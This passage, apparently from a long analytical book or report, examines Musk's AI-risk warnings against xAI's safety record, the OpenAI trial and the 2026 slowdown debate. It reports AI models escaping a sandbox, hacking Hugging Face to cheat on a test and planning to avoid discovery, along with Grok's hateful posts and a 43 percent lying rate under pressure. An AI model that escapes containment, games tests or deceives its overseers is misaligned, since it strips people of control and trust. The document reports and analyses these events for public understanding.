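On 11 December, Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws, ignoring two drafts of their own that populists had sent the White House in the previous week, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). Because an executive order cannot cancel a state's law, this one told federal lawyers to challenge such laws in court and told agencies to withhold some grants from states that kept them. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level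 AI Regulation* (2025) credits Sacks with championing the order, after months of lobbying by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz. All three companies had also opposed SB 1047.

Musk does not seem to have taken a clear public position on either the moratorium or the order. Both would have threatened laws like the one he had said California "should probably pass", and endorsing that bill had put him on the populists' side before most of them had considered the question. At the end of December xAI sued California over a different law, which requires developers to describe the data they use to train their models. The case concerned trade secrets and free speech, not safety tests, so it doesn't prove that Musk had changed his mind about state safety rules, but it was his company's clearest action on state AI laws that year.

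The argument over preemption continued after the order. In January 2026 a White House correspondent told Bannon on his show that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention on AI, and that three of them had united against the one led by Andreessen, which wanted faster development (Perrotta, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*, 2026). In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed blocking state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). States were still taking the lead on AI rules that December, according to Keith (*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

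## xAI's safety record and the OpenAI trial, 2023 to 2026

Musk could blame other people for federal AI policy, but xAI was his own company. The best evidence of whether he acted on his warnings is how xAI tested its models, what it published and what it did when something went wrong.

### Why he builds what he fears

When Musk presented xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause wasn't realistic, so he would build it himself. In June 2025 he told an audience of young engineers that AI was coming with or without him and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He sounded more fatalistic a few weeks later at the launch of xAI's model Grok 4, where he said that AI would most likely be good for people, but that even if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves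 bad for humanity*).

In court in April 2026 he was more confident. "If we build the robots," he testified, "I can make sure that they're safe" (*Everything You Missed From Elon Musk’s Testimony in the OpenAI Trial*). By August he seemed to have given up that claim. He told staff at Cursor, a coding software company that SpaceX had bought, that AI would inevitably become too advanced for humans to control, and that his company therefore had to build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asks why it would matter who built it first if nobody could control it.

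It could matter a great deal. A system might be beyond anyone's control and still have the aims that its first developer gave it, and in that case people should care very much who that developer is. So Musk's position is coherent, but whether it justifies building AI depends on some quantities he rarely discusses. Let $p$ be the chance of catastrophe if xAI stays out of the race, and $q$ the lower chance if xAI builds the decisive system. Let $s$ be the chance that xAI gets there first, and $d$ the extra risk from one more competitor making everybody hurry. Joining the race reduces the danger only if

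$$s(p-q)>d$$

Suppose xAI has a one in five chance of winning, and that its winning would cut the risk from 15 percent to 10. Joining then lowers the expected risk by one percentage point, and the benefit disappears if the added competition raises the risk by the same amount.

Musk has talked a lot about why he trusts himself more than Larry Page or Sam Altman, which concerns $p-q$, and much less about $d$. The computer scientist Stuart Russell addressed $d$ as an expert witness for Musk. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he told the court the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. Musk had made this bet before, when he helped found OpenAI as a safer counterweight to Google, and OpenAI became the rival he trusts least.

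The other doubtful quantity is $q$, which depends on how carefully xAI works.

### The Hitler posts and Grok 4

On 8 July 2025 Grok attacked Jews on X, praised Hitler and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted most of the worst posts and said it had acted to stop hate speech before Grok posted it.

Four days later the company apologised and gave a technical explanation. A chatbot's answers depend partly on its training and partly on a system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation. xAI said an update had reactivated outdated code in the version of Grok that replies to people on X. This code added instructions not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone and language of the post Grok was answering. For about 16 hours, Grok matched the tone of extremist posts. xAI said the underlying model was not at fault.

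The explanation is plausible, but less than two months earlier xAI had promised to prevent exactly this kind of failure, in which a few untested sentences reach the public. In May 2025 Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It said staff would review future changes and a team would monitor Grok around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts, which most rivals do not do.

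Musk said afterwards that Grok had been too eager to please its users, which is a fair description of the fault. The makers of a supposedly truth-seeking machine had not foreseen how it would interpret their instructions. That failure supports Musk's general warning about AI, but not his claim to be the person who should build such machines.

xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the Hitler posts. Musk called it "the smartest AI in the world" and the speed of progress "a little terrifying". The company released the model without a model card, the document in which developers describe what a model can do, how they tested it for dangers and what they found. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this irresponsible. They worked for competitors, and the industry's habits were not perfect: Google had published the card for one of its main models weeks late that spring, and OpenAI had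 released a model with none. But an undocumented launch was a strange choice for a man who thought his product might be terrifying. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results.

The card appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. It covered deception, hacking ability and knowledge useful for biological and chemical weapons, and described filters xAI had added to block requests for help with such weapons. By then the Defense Department had given xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, on the same terms as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

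### A safety framework with a lenient threshold

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks, documents stating which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. xAI produced a draft in February 2025 but missed its own May deadline for finishing it. It published the full version on the same day as the Grok 4 model card.

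This framework covered malicious use and loss of control, and it set numerical limits, which many frameworks lack. For malicious use, xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 of a set of forbidden questions.

To assess loss-of-control risk, xAI relied on MASK, a test that Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety had helped to create. MASK establishes what a model treats as true, then measures how often it lies under pressure. xAI would release a model if it lied less than half the time, and Grok 4 passed with a rate of about 43 percent.

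Honesty is worth measuring, but a model that lies in four cases out of ten is hardly reliable, and xAI set its limit just above its best model's existing rate. Even a low score would not settle the question of risk, because MASK does not test the abilities the extinction argument depends on, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer, resist a shutdown or speed up AI research.

### Undressing people on request

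In late December 2025, X users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people, and many asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

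On 9 January xAI restricted image-making on X to paying subscribers. Less than a week later it said it had stopped Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked the chatbot. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, followed by California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok and accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor X.

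This failure differed from the Hitler posts because Grok did what users asked, and xAI had chosen to put few limits on their requests. The harm was serious, but it is weak evidence about whether xAI could control a much more capable system. It is better evidence of how the company weighed a foreseeable danger against a popular feature. A developer has to make the same kind of judgement before releasing a model that might help someone build a weapon.

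Musk's view of chatbot restrictions may explain some of this. He had argued since 2022 that they often amounted to political bias. In February 2026 two former employees told The Verge that xAI had neglected safety, and one said that for Musk, safety meant censorship. Both spoke anonymously and may have had grievances, but their account fits what the company did.

Several people who might have objected had already left xAI. CNN reported in January that three members of the company's small safety team had left in the weeks before the image scandal. Igor Babuschkin, one of the founders, had left the previous August to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research. By mid-February, half of the 12 founders had left. Founders leave start-ups for many reasons, and most of those who left xAI did not mention safety.

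SpaceX absorbed xAI the same month. Musk said AI would soon need more electricity than was practical on Earth, so he wanted to put data centres in orbit. The merger also made it harder to question him about xAI in court. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) points out that he could avoid discussing the company because SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the law limits what executives may say during that period.

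### How xAI compares with its rivals

The Future of Life Institute, which Musk once funded, has a panel of outside experts grade AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) ranked xAI fourth of eight companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July and still the latest edition in early December, ranked xAI seventh of nine. The scores below run from 0 to 4.3.

| | xAI, Dec. 2025 | xAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, July 2026 | Meta, July 2026 |
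|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 1.17 | 0.65 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 |
| Risk assessment | D | D- | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | F | F | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | C | D | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |

The row on existential safety is closest to Musk's own concern. It covers how a company plans to keep control of very advanced AI, how it monitors its own systems and what safety research it does. The reviewers thought no company did this well, but they found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or was working on the problem. They also found "gaping holes" in its testing, which included nothing on whether its models could do AI research. The framework didn't name anyone with the authority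 to stop a release, or any group to audit or oversee the decision, so they considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

xAI did earn some credit. The reviewers found useful analysis of threats in the framework, and graded it above those of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies that had not published one. DeepSeek and Mistral, the leading French developer, also had none and scored lower than xAI overall. In the spring of 2026 xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test its models, as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reports. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed at the same time, and OpenAI and Anthropic already belonged to the programme.

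These grades are expert opinions, and the institute that organises them campaigns for stricter rules. xAI did not return the institute's questionnaire for the July edition, so it may do some safety work that the reviewers never heard about. The reviewers also considered no evidence after 3 June, so the grades do not cover Grok 4.5, which *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that xAI released in July. Hostility to Musk is unlikely to explain the low marks, though, because one of the seven reviewers was Russell, his own expert witness.

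xAI's rivals had not behaved especially well either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. OpenAI and Google also faced lawsuits alleging that chatbots had encouraged users to kill themselves. Musk can fairly say that nobody in the industry has a credible plan for superintelligence, but he cannot claim that xAI has a better one. On most measures, xAI's practice also departed further from his warnings than its rivals' practice did from their own more moderate warnings.

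### Accepting some rules and fighting others

xAI's attitude to regulation was closer to what Musk had said. The European Union's code of practice shows developers how to comply with its AI law, and has chapters on safety and security, transparency, and copyright. In July 2025 xAI signed only the one on safety and security. It called other parts of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an over-reach. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all three chapters, while Meta signed none.

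xAI's lawsuit against California's training-data law was consistent with this position, since the law concerns copyright and privacy more than catastrophe. A federal court refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI appealed the refusal to the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, and California argued there that the law gives the public useful information, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

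Along with Musk's support for SB 1047, this suggests that he fairly consistently accepts rules meant to prevent disasters and resists rules about data, copyright or what a chatbot may say. That position also makes xAI's poor testing harder to excuse, because a company that agrees with the purpose of a rule has less reason to do only the minimum.

### What Musk wanted from the OpenAI case

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. He withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. By the time of the trial he had two main claims left, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He argued that he had funded OpenAI to develop AI safely as a nonprofit. He said Altman and Greg Brockman had taken the charity's work and staff to build a company, now worth more than $850 billion, from which they and their investors profited. He also sued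 Microsoft for helping them.

Musk asked the court to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, remove Altman and Brockman, and order the defendants to give up as much as $134 billion, according to Bloomberg Government. A few weeks before the trial, he asked that any money go to OpenAI's nonprofit instead of to him. This made it harder to say that he was suing for personal gain, although winning would still have crippled xAI's main competitor.

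OpenAI replied that his donations came with no conditions and that he had wanted a for-profit company himself, as long as he controlled it. It had also countersued in April 2025, accusing him of using bad-faith tactics to slow it down. Two months earlier, Musk and a group of investors had offered to buy OpenAI's assets. According to Piedmont Exedra, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt used the offer to suggest that Musk did not object to profit when he would be the one making it.

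The trial opened in Oakland on 28 April 2026, and both sides faced embarrassing evidence. Altman testified that Musk had felt he needed "total control" of any for-profit company and had speculated about passing it on to his children. Brockman remembered Musk saying that people "needed to know he was in charge". Musk's lawyers had Brockman's private journal, in which he had asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. In another entry he wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

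Musk told the jury that he had been a "fool", the same word he had used in a 2017 email complaining that he was providing "free funding for you to create a startup" (The Ringer, 2026). He gave his best answer when Savitt asked why he had never set up a nonprofit to develop advanced AI if that mattered so much to him: "I did. I created OpenAI."

Musk's testimony about his own company, xAI, went worse. He said that people building advanced AI should not need to make money, then acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit business. It had started as a benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public good as well as its shareholders. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning a charitable purpose. He also admitted that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, meaning it had trained its own models on their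 answers.

Savitt questioned how much Musk knew about safety at either company. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026), Musk failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial and had to answer for calling OpenAI's safety team "jackasses". He replied "Why would it be a card?" when Savitt asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the kind of document xAI had failed to publish with Grok 4.

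### The judge rules out extinction

Early in his testimony, Musk told the jury that AI could cure diseases and make everyone wealthy, "but it could also kill everyone" (NTD, *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*). Fortune (2026) reported that he preferred a future like *Star Trek* to one like *The Terminator*, and that he expected AI to be smarter than any human as soon as the following year.

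When Musk returned to the subject, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the jury out and told him "not to talk about extinction again", according to the Center for AI Safety. She also refused to let Russell discuss any catastrophic or extinction event. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that her earlier ruling had only excluded numerical estimates. He said it was ironic that OpenAI claimed to care about safety but did not want the jury to hear about the greatest risk, which he called real. "I believe that you believe that," she answered, adding that it was also ironic that Musk was developing the same technology.

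Her legal reason was relevance, since the jury had to decide whether OpenAI had broken promises about a charity, and the answer did not depend on how dangerous AI was. Russell could still talk about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and users whom chatbots had led into psychosis. Savitt did not dispute that advanced AI was dangerous. He argued, as Axios put it, that Musk's concern seemed to sharpen "whenever someone else had the wheel". So the extinction argument went unexamined in the most widely reported legal dispute about AI, and people who followed it mostly heard two rich men accuse each other of greed.

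The jurors also heard a little about politics, after Musk's lawyers failed to keep his ties to Trump out of the case. The jury was drawn from the San Francisco Bay Area, a strongly Democratic region, but the ground on which it decided the case gives no sign that those ties affected it.

### Too late to sue

On 18 May, all nine jurors agreed in less than two hours that Musk had waited too long to sue. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports their finding that he knew about OpenAI's restructuring plans by 2021, which put his 2024 lawsuit outside the three-year limit. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding at once and dismissed the claims.

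In September 2020, after OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3, Musk posted publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He testified that Altman had later reassured him that the organisation was still true to its mission. That may be so, but the post made it hard for him to persuade a jury that he didn't suspect anything until years afterwards.

The jurors never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also did not decide OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business. Both sides treated the result as proof of their own account, though a finding about dates supports neither. Savitt said it confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", as Michigan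 Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and wrote that the only question was when the defendants had stolen the charity.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, saying the decision set a precedent for looting charities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. His chances look poor because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge said so much evidence supported this finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

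xAI had brought a separate case that accused OpenAI of inducing one of its former engineers to steal trade secrets. Another judge dismissed it in June, finding that xAI had not shown this, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI appealed in July, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) records.

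### Does the hypocrisy discredit the warning?

Musk's critics have used this record mainly against him, not against the idea that AI is dangerous. The judge's remark about irony concerned his consistency. Landymore cites Grok's racism and its praise for Musk as reasons not to trust him with the technology, an objection that matters mainly if the technology can do harm. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concludes that it is hard for any AI leader to claim the moral high ground. None of them argues that xAI's carelessness is evidence that superhuman AI would be safe.

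Even if Musk is a hypocrite, that would be a bad reason to dismiss AI extinction risk. His character doesn't affect whether a machine with the wrong goals would resist being switched off, and anyone can examine the reasoning.

Musk offers no calculation that others could check when he gives his odds of annihilation. He is asking people to trust his judgement and his access to the most advanced systems, so his honesty and care are relevant. People may reasonably ask whether someone who believed those odds would launch a model without publishing its safety tests. He might if he thought he had to win a race, so his behaviour doesn't prove he is insincere. But it does make his estimate less useful as evidence, particularly to people who have no time to study the argument and must judge it by who is making it.

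Those people do not have to rely on Musk. Geoffrey Hinton, who gives the same estimate, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the danger.

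## Autumn 2026: Musk backs a slowdown, Trump calls the danger a hoax

In September 2026 Musk and Trump took opposite sides on whether AI could destroy humanity. On Saturday 12 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI seemed to agree that the industry should slow down. But Musk endorsed the warning and not the slowdown, a narrower position than many reports suggested. Two days after the apparent agreement, Trump called the danger a hoax.

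### What Musk said over the summer

On 20 July Musk recorded the interview in which The Economist's editor asked him about his odds of disaster. *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the interview by 赵, reports that he also said AI would probably surpass human intelligence in about five years and that people were unlikely to be in control in ten. She asked whether he would board a rocket that had a 10 to 20 percent chance of exploding and killing him. He said he would, and that all anyone could do was make the bad outcome less likely. He added that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to, and that by about 2036 it would most likely give everyone whatever they wanted. He advised people to "enjoy the ride", a phrase The News International quoted in its headline, *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026).

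The rocket is a poor comparison because a passenger chooses to risk his own life, while someone who builds a dangerous AI also risks everyone else's. A passenger can also decline to fly, whereas Musk says humanity cannot opt out of AI.

The day after the recording, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off system for running tests. They had then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Musk responded to a list of recent AI news, including the attack, by posting "We are in the Singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses people and changes the world too quickly for them to predict or control.

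Musk did support some oversight that month. Demis Hassabis, who had first persuaded him to worry about AI, proposed an American-led body that would test the most advanced models for hacking ability, biological risks and deceptive behaviour before companies deployed them. Hassabis modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Musk publicly endorsed the idea, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*.

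On 1 September, however, he told ministers from the G20 group of large economies that governments should make new technologies "default legal". He argued that heavy regulation slows innovation and favours established companies over start-ups. SmokingJoe's *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion Humanoid Robots* (2026) summarises the speech on Free Republic, a conservative online forum. Musk could want tests for a few extremely powerful models and freedom for everything else without contradicting himself, but someone who heard only this speech would have thought he opposed AI rules.

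### From a resignation to "Dario is right"

On the morning of Wednesday 9 September, Musk predicted that AI would double the world economy. *Musk Said AI Would Double the World Economy* (Phillips, 2026) recounts that a warning came from inside Anthropic about two hours later. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives".

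Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, then said he personally put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent, which was close to the lower end of Musk's estimate. He added that nobody had yet solved how to align superintelligence, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), a Chinese news report.

On Saturday Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay of nearly 4,000 words called "We Must Pace the Frontier", using the industry's name for the most capable models. His main fear was that AI would soon do so much of the work of improving AI that companies could no longer control the result. His example was the attack on Hugging Face. In a passage quoted in Day's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (2026), he said that the attack would be easy to dismiss because it did so little damage, but that a more capable group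 of equally misaligned agents could have caused a catastrophe. He also warned that AI could spread "persistent bots" around the internet that would be almost impossible to remove, according to Wheatley's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026).

Amodei did not want companies to stop. He wanted them to leave more time between major advances, so that safety work could catch up. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, summarises the steps he proposed:

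- outside evaluators would work inside the leading laboratories, with the same access as employees;
- AI companies in democratic countries would coordinate with one another;
- governments would eventually reach a global agreement that included China.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors. Within hours, Sam Altman wrote that he agreed about pacing the frontier and that OpenAI would accept evaluators on the same terms. Musk's whole response was "Dario is right."

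Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026) reported that three chief executives were calling for a global slowdown. CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) described Altman and Musk a little more cautiously, as agreeing with Amodei's assessment. Of the three, only Amodei and Altman had promised to take any action.

### What Musk had agreed with

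Musk explained himself a day or two later at the All-In Summit, a Los Angeles conference run by the hosts of a technology podcast. He appeared by video from Memphis, where he was sleeping in a trailer while helping install more AI chips in xAI's computing centre.

One of the hosts asked Musk whether he thought Amodei was right about the danger or about the solution. Musk said he had perhaps gone further than he should have and had tried to clarify his post on X, but far fewer people saw the clarification. He had meant that AI was now very dangerous, and that the risk could grow exponentially unless companies got better at safety. 李 published a Chinese transcript of the exchange in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*.

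It is understandable that people misunderstood Musk. The title of Amodei's essay demanded a slowdown, and Musk had said without qualification that Amodei was right. In 2023 Musk had signed a call for a complete six-month halt, although he expected nobody to follow it. Now he would not support a milder slowdown, even though the heads of two of his main competitors had just said they were willing to try one.

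He was emphatic about the danger, telling the hosts that the agents had attacked Hugging Face for a week and had gained administrator access to OpenAI's servers before OpenAI noticed. The agents' "thinking traces", the text a model produces as it works through a problem, showed them planning how to avoid discovery. He concluded that any sufficiently intelligent model seems to try to escape its restrictions.

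A host then asked how hacking would lead to everybody's death. Musk answered that an AI might take control of military systems and launch weapons. When the host objected that those systems had no connection to the internet, Musk said they probably still received software updates from time to time. This route is possible, but one remark about updates does little to show that it is likely. Musk did not develop the much stronger argument about an AI that resists being switched off.

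### Letting competitors test the models

Musk had his own plan, which he had described to The Economist in July. A company about to release a powerful model would give its competitors access a week or two early. They would use an API, which would let them send the model requests and receive its answers without having a copy of it. Each competitor would run its own safety tests and raise the alarm if it found something wrong. The companies would also hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security.

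In July Musk said government should act only if a company failed to deal with a problem that someone had flagged. He thought officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model was fit for release. At the summit he accepted that Congress might eventually create a regulator, but said the companies could start testing one another's models at once. He wanted the arrangement to become global and thought China's participation was essential, according to 东方财富网's *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺”* (2026).

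Musk's main argument was that companies should not judge the safety of their own models. Developers stop noticing their own mistakes, much as writers do when they proofread their own books. A developer can also keep adjusting a model until it passes a familiar set of tests, which may not make it any safer. Competitors would bring different tests and have a commercial reason to look hard for faults. Musk compared the plan to film ratings, which the American film industry adopted to prevent government censorship.

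The complaint about companies grading their own homework is a good one. xAI, for example, set a lenient pass mark for its own honesty test. Musk's remedy also has the advantage of needing no new law.

It does need companies to show each other products they normally keep secret. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but do not share unreleased models. xAI has not joined the forum.

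The hosts asked Musk whether companies might use the tests to steal one another's work. He replied that any attempt to distil a model would be visible in the logs, and he suggested that companies publish their testing software for others to use. But copying appears in logs only after it has begun. Musk's competitors also had a particular reason to worry, because he had admitted in court that spring that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models.

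A competitor testing a rival's model might also exaggerate a fault to delay its launch, or be lenient because the rival would soon be testing the competitor's own model. Under Musk's plan, testers who found something alarming could not prevent the release and could only tell the public or the government.

Perhaps the biggest weakness is that the tests would come so late. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a review just before release would come too late to stop an escape earlier in development. If a model can hide its plans from the company that made it, it may also be able to hide them from a competitor with two weeks' access. Amodei's evaluators would have a better chance of noticing, because they would work inside the company and see how it trained and used its models.

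The two plans would also affect the pace of development differently. Musk's would delay each release by a week or two but let companies train the next model as fast as they liked, so he was not asking xAI to give up much.

### Trump's reply

Trump had already rejected Amodei's idea during a visit to Ireland. According to Grech, he said it would hand an advantage to China and attributed the concern to unnamed "negative forces". On Monday 14 September he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at the All-In Summit and put the call on speaker. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told him. "The whole thing is a hoax." Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, took him to mean the recent wave of warnings about catastrophe. The same day Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail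 AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Trump's government had acted as if AI posed some risk. In June he had signed an order asking AI companies to voluntarily let the government examine unreleased models.

Huang was milder than the president. He praised Coxon for showing "great courage" and said companies should pause or slow their work if they felt it was out of control. He also said predictions of the end of the world were "not grounded in science". As Scribner notes, Nvidia supplies the chips for advanced AI and has an enormous stake in its success.

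Musk's appearance at the summit probably wasn't an answer to Trump, though some Chinese reports make it look like one by dating it to 15 September. SmokingJoe's *Elon Musk & Gwynne Shotwell on AI Risks and Peer Review* (2026) linked to the video late in the evening of 14 September, Pacific time, so Musk had spoken by then, possibly before Trump's call. In 李's slightly shortened transcript, Trump does not come up in the discussion of AI's dangers.

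Musk nonetheless contradicted Trump in substance. He said that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI were warning the public about their own models and that the public should believe them. Trump told the same conference that the warnings were false. Republicans who trusted both men had to choose which one to believe, so polls from that autumn are especially useful for separating their influence.

Grech complained on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had defended their position since Trump attacked it. This gives Musk too little credit for what he said about the danger at the summit, but it is fair about the slowdown, which he had by then stopped short of endorsing.

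Musk had good reasons to avoid a quarrel when Trump called the danger of AI a hoax. The two had made up less than a year earlier, after a 2025 dispute in which Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk may also have seen little to disagree about, since he wanted AI companies to act before the government did. Still, he had left Trump's advisory councils in 2017 over climate change, which he considered a smaller threat than AI, and he made no comparable protest this time.

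When Trump issued an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Musk even promised to rename his company SpaceXSI. Trump's order used the term more as a boast, whereas Hinton, Bannon and tens of thousands of others had used it in October 2025 for what they wanted governments to prohibit.

### Musk's odds since 2023

TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* reports that Musk also joked about the subject at the summit, saying that we are all going to die anyway. The joke resembles his remark to The Economist about the heat death of the universe. Both treat the possible death of everyone alive as ordinary mortality, which makes it harder to tell how worried he is.

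The odds he has given are a little more informative.

| Date | Occasion | What he said about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Interview with Tucker Carlson | AI could destroy civilization; no number |
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | 10 to 20 percent chance that AI ends humanity |
| October 2024 | Conference in Riyadh | 10 to 20 percent chance of AI "going very badly" |
| February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | 20 percent chance of annihilation |
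| July 2026 | Interview with The Economist | "Not zero"; he did not dispute 10 to 20 percent |
| September 2026 | Ted Cruz, recalling what Musk told him | 10 to 20 percent |

Musk's estimate hardly changed in two and a half years, while AI systems learned to do work that takes skilled people days, xAI became a major developer, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. Some of this might reasonably have raised his estimate, and better safety research might have lowered it. These effects may have cancelled out, but more probably 10 to 20 percent is just the figure he is used to giving, and it means little more than that he thinks the danger is serious but survival is more likely.

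This also makes his claim about exponential growth hard to interpret. If the risk rises exponentially as models improve, an estimate from early 2024 should be badly out of date by now. He might mean that the number already accounts for future progress, but he has not said so.

### Predicting doom and selling shares

One of the most widely repeated lines from the summit mocked AI companies for saying they had a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity and then asking investors how many shares they would like. 凤凰网 attributes it to Musk, who supposedly called the combination a crazy game of four-dimensional chess. A video caption, 华尔街见闻's *马斯克吐槽AI巨头*, also attributes the line to him. In 李's transcript, however, one of the hosts says a very similar line. The transcript separates the speakers, so it is probably more reliable, unless Musk repeated the point in a passage it leaves out.

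The target was mainly Anthropic. 凤凰网 cites a Reuters report that Anthropic hoped to raise up to $100 billion by going public at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Altman had said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, giving safety as one reason.

Asking people to invest in something that might kill them creates a tension, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. Executives might exaggerate the danger because it makes their product sound powerful. They might equally believe in it and still want the money, because a company that can't pay for computing power will fall behind competitors it considers less careful. Musk gives much the same reason for building AI himself.

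He was badly placed to make the accusation in any case. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was itself listed on Nasdaq by July, as the ticker in Webull's report shows. It was also doing business with Anthropic. In November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026), Musk mocked Anthropic's fears and suggested that it could create the superintelligence it was afraid of. Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, or $15 billion a year.

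That contract gives Musk a financial interest in the AI race even when xAI is behind. If Anthropic trained its models more slowly, it might need less of SpaceX's computing power. He may have had other reasons to reject the slowdown, but he was no longer a neutral judge of Anthropic's plan.

### Reactions on the right and the left

Some conservatives took the September warning seriously. *The American Conservative*, a magazine sceptical of both big business and foreign wars, published Day's report the afternoon the essay came out. Day opens by saying that "Elon Musk and two other technology CEOs" had called for a slowdown, although Musk had written only three words and Amodei thousands. The picture above the report shows Musk with Trump in the Oval Office. Day quotes Amodei's reasoning at some length and offers no rebuttal.

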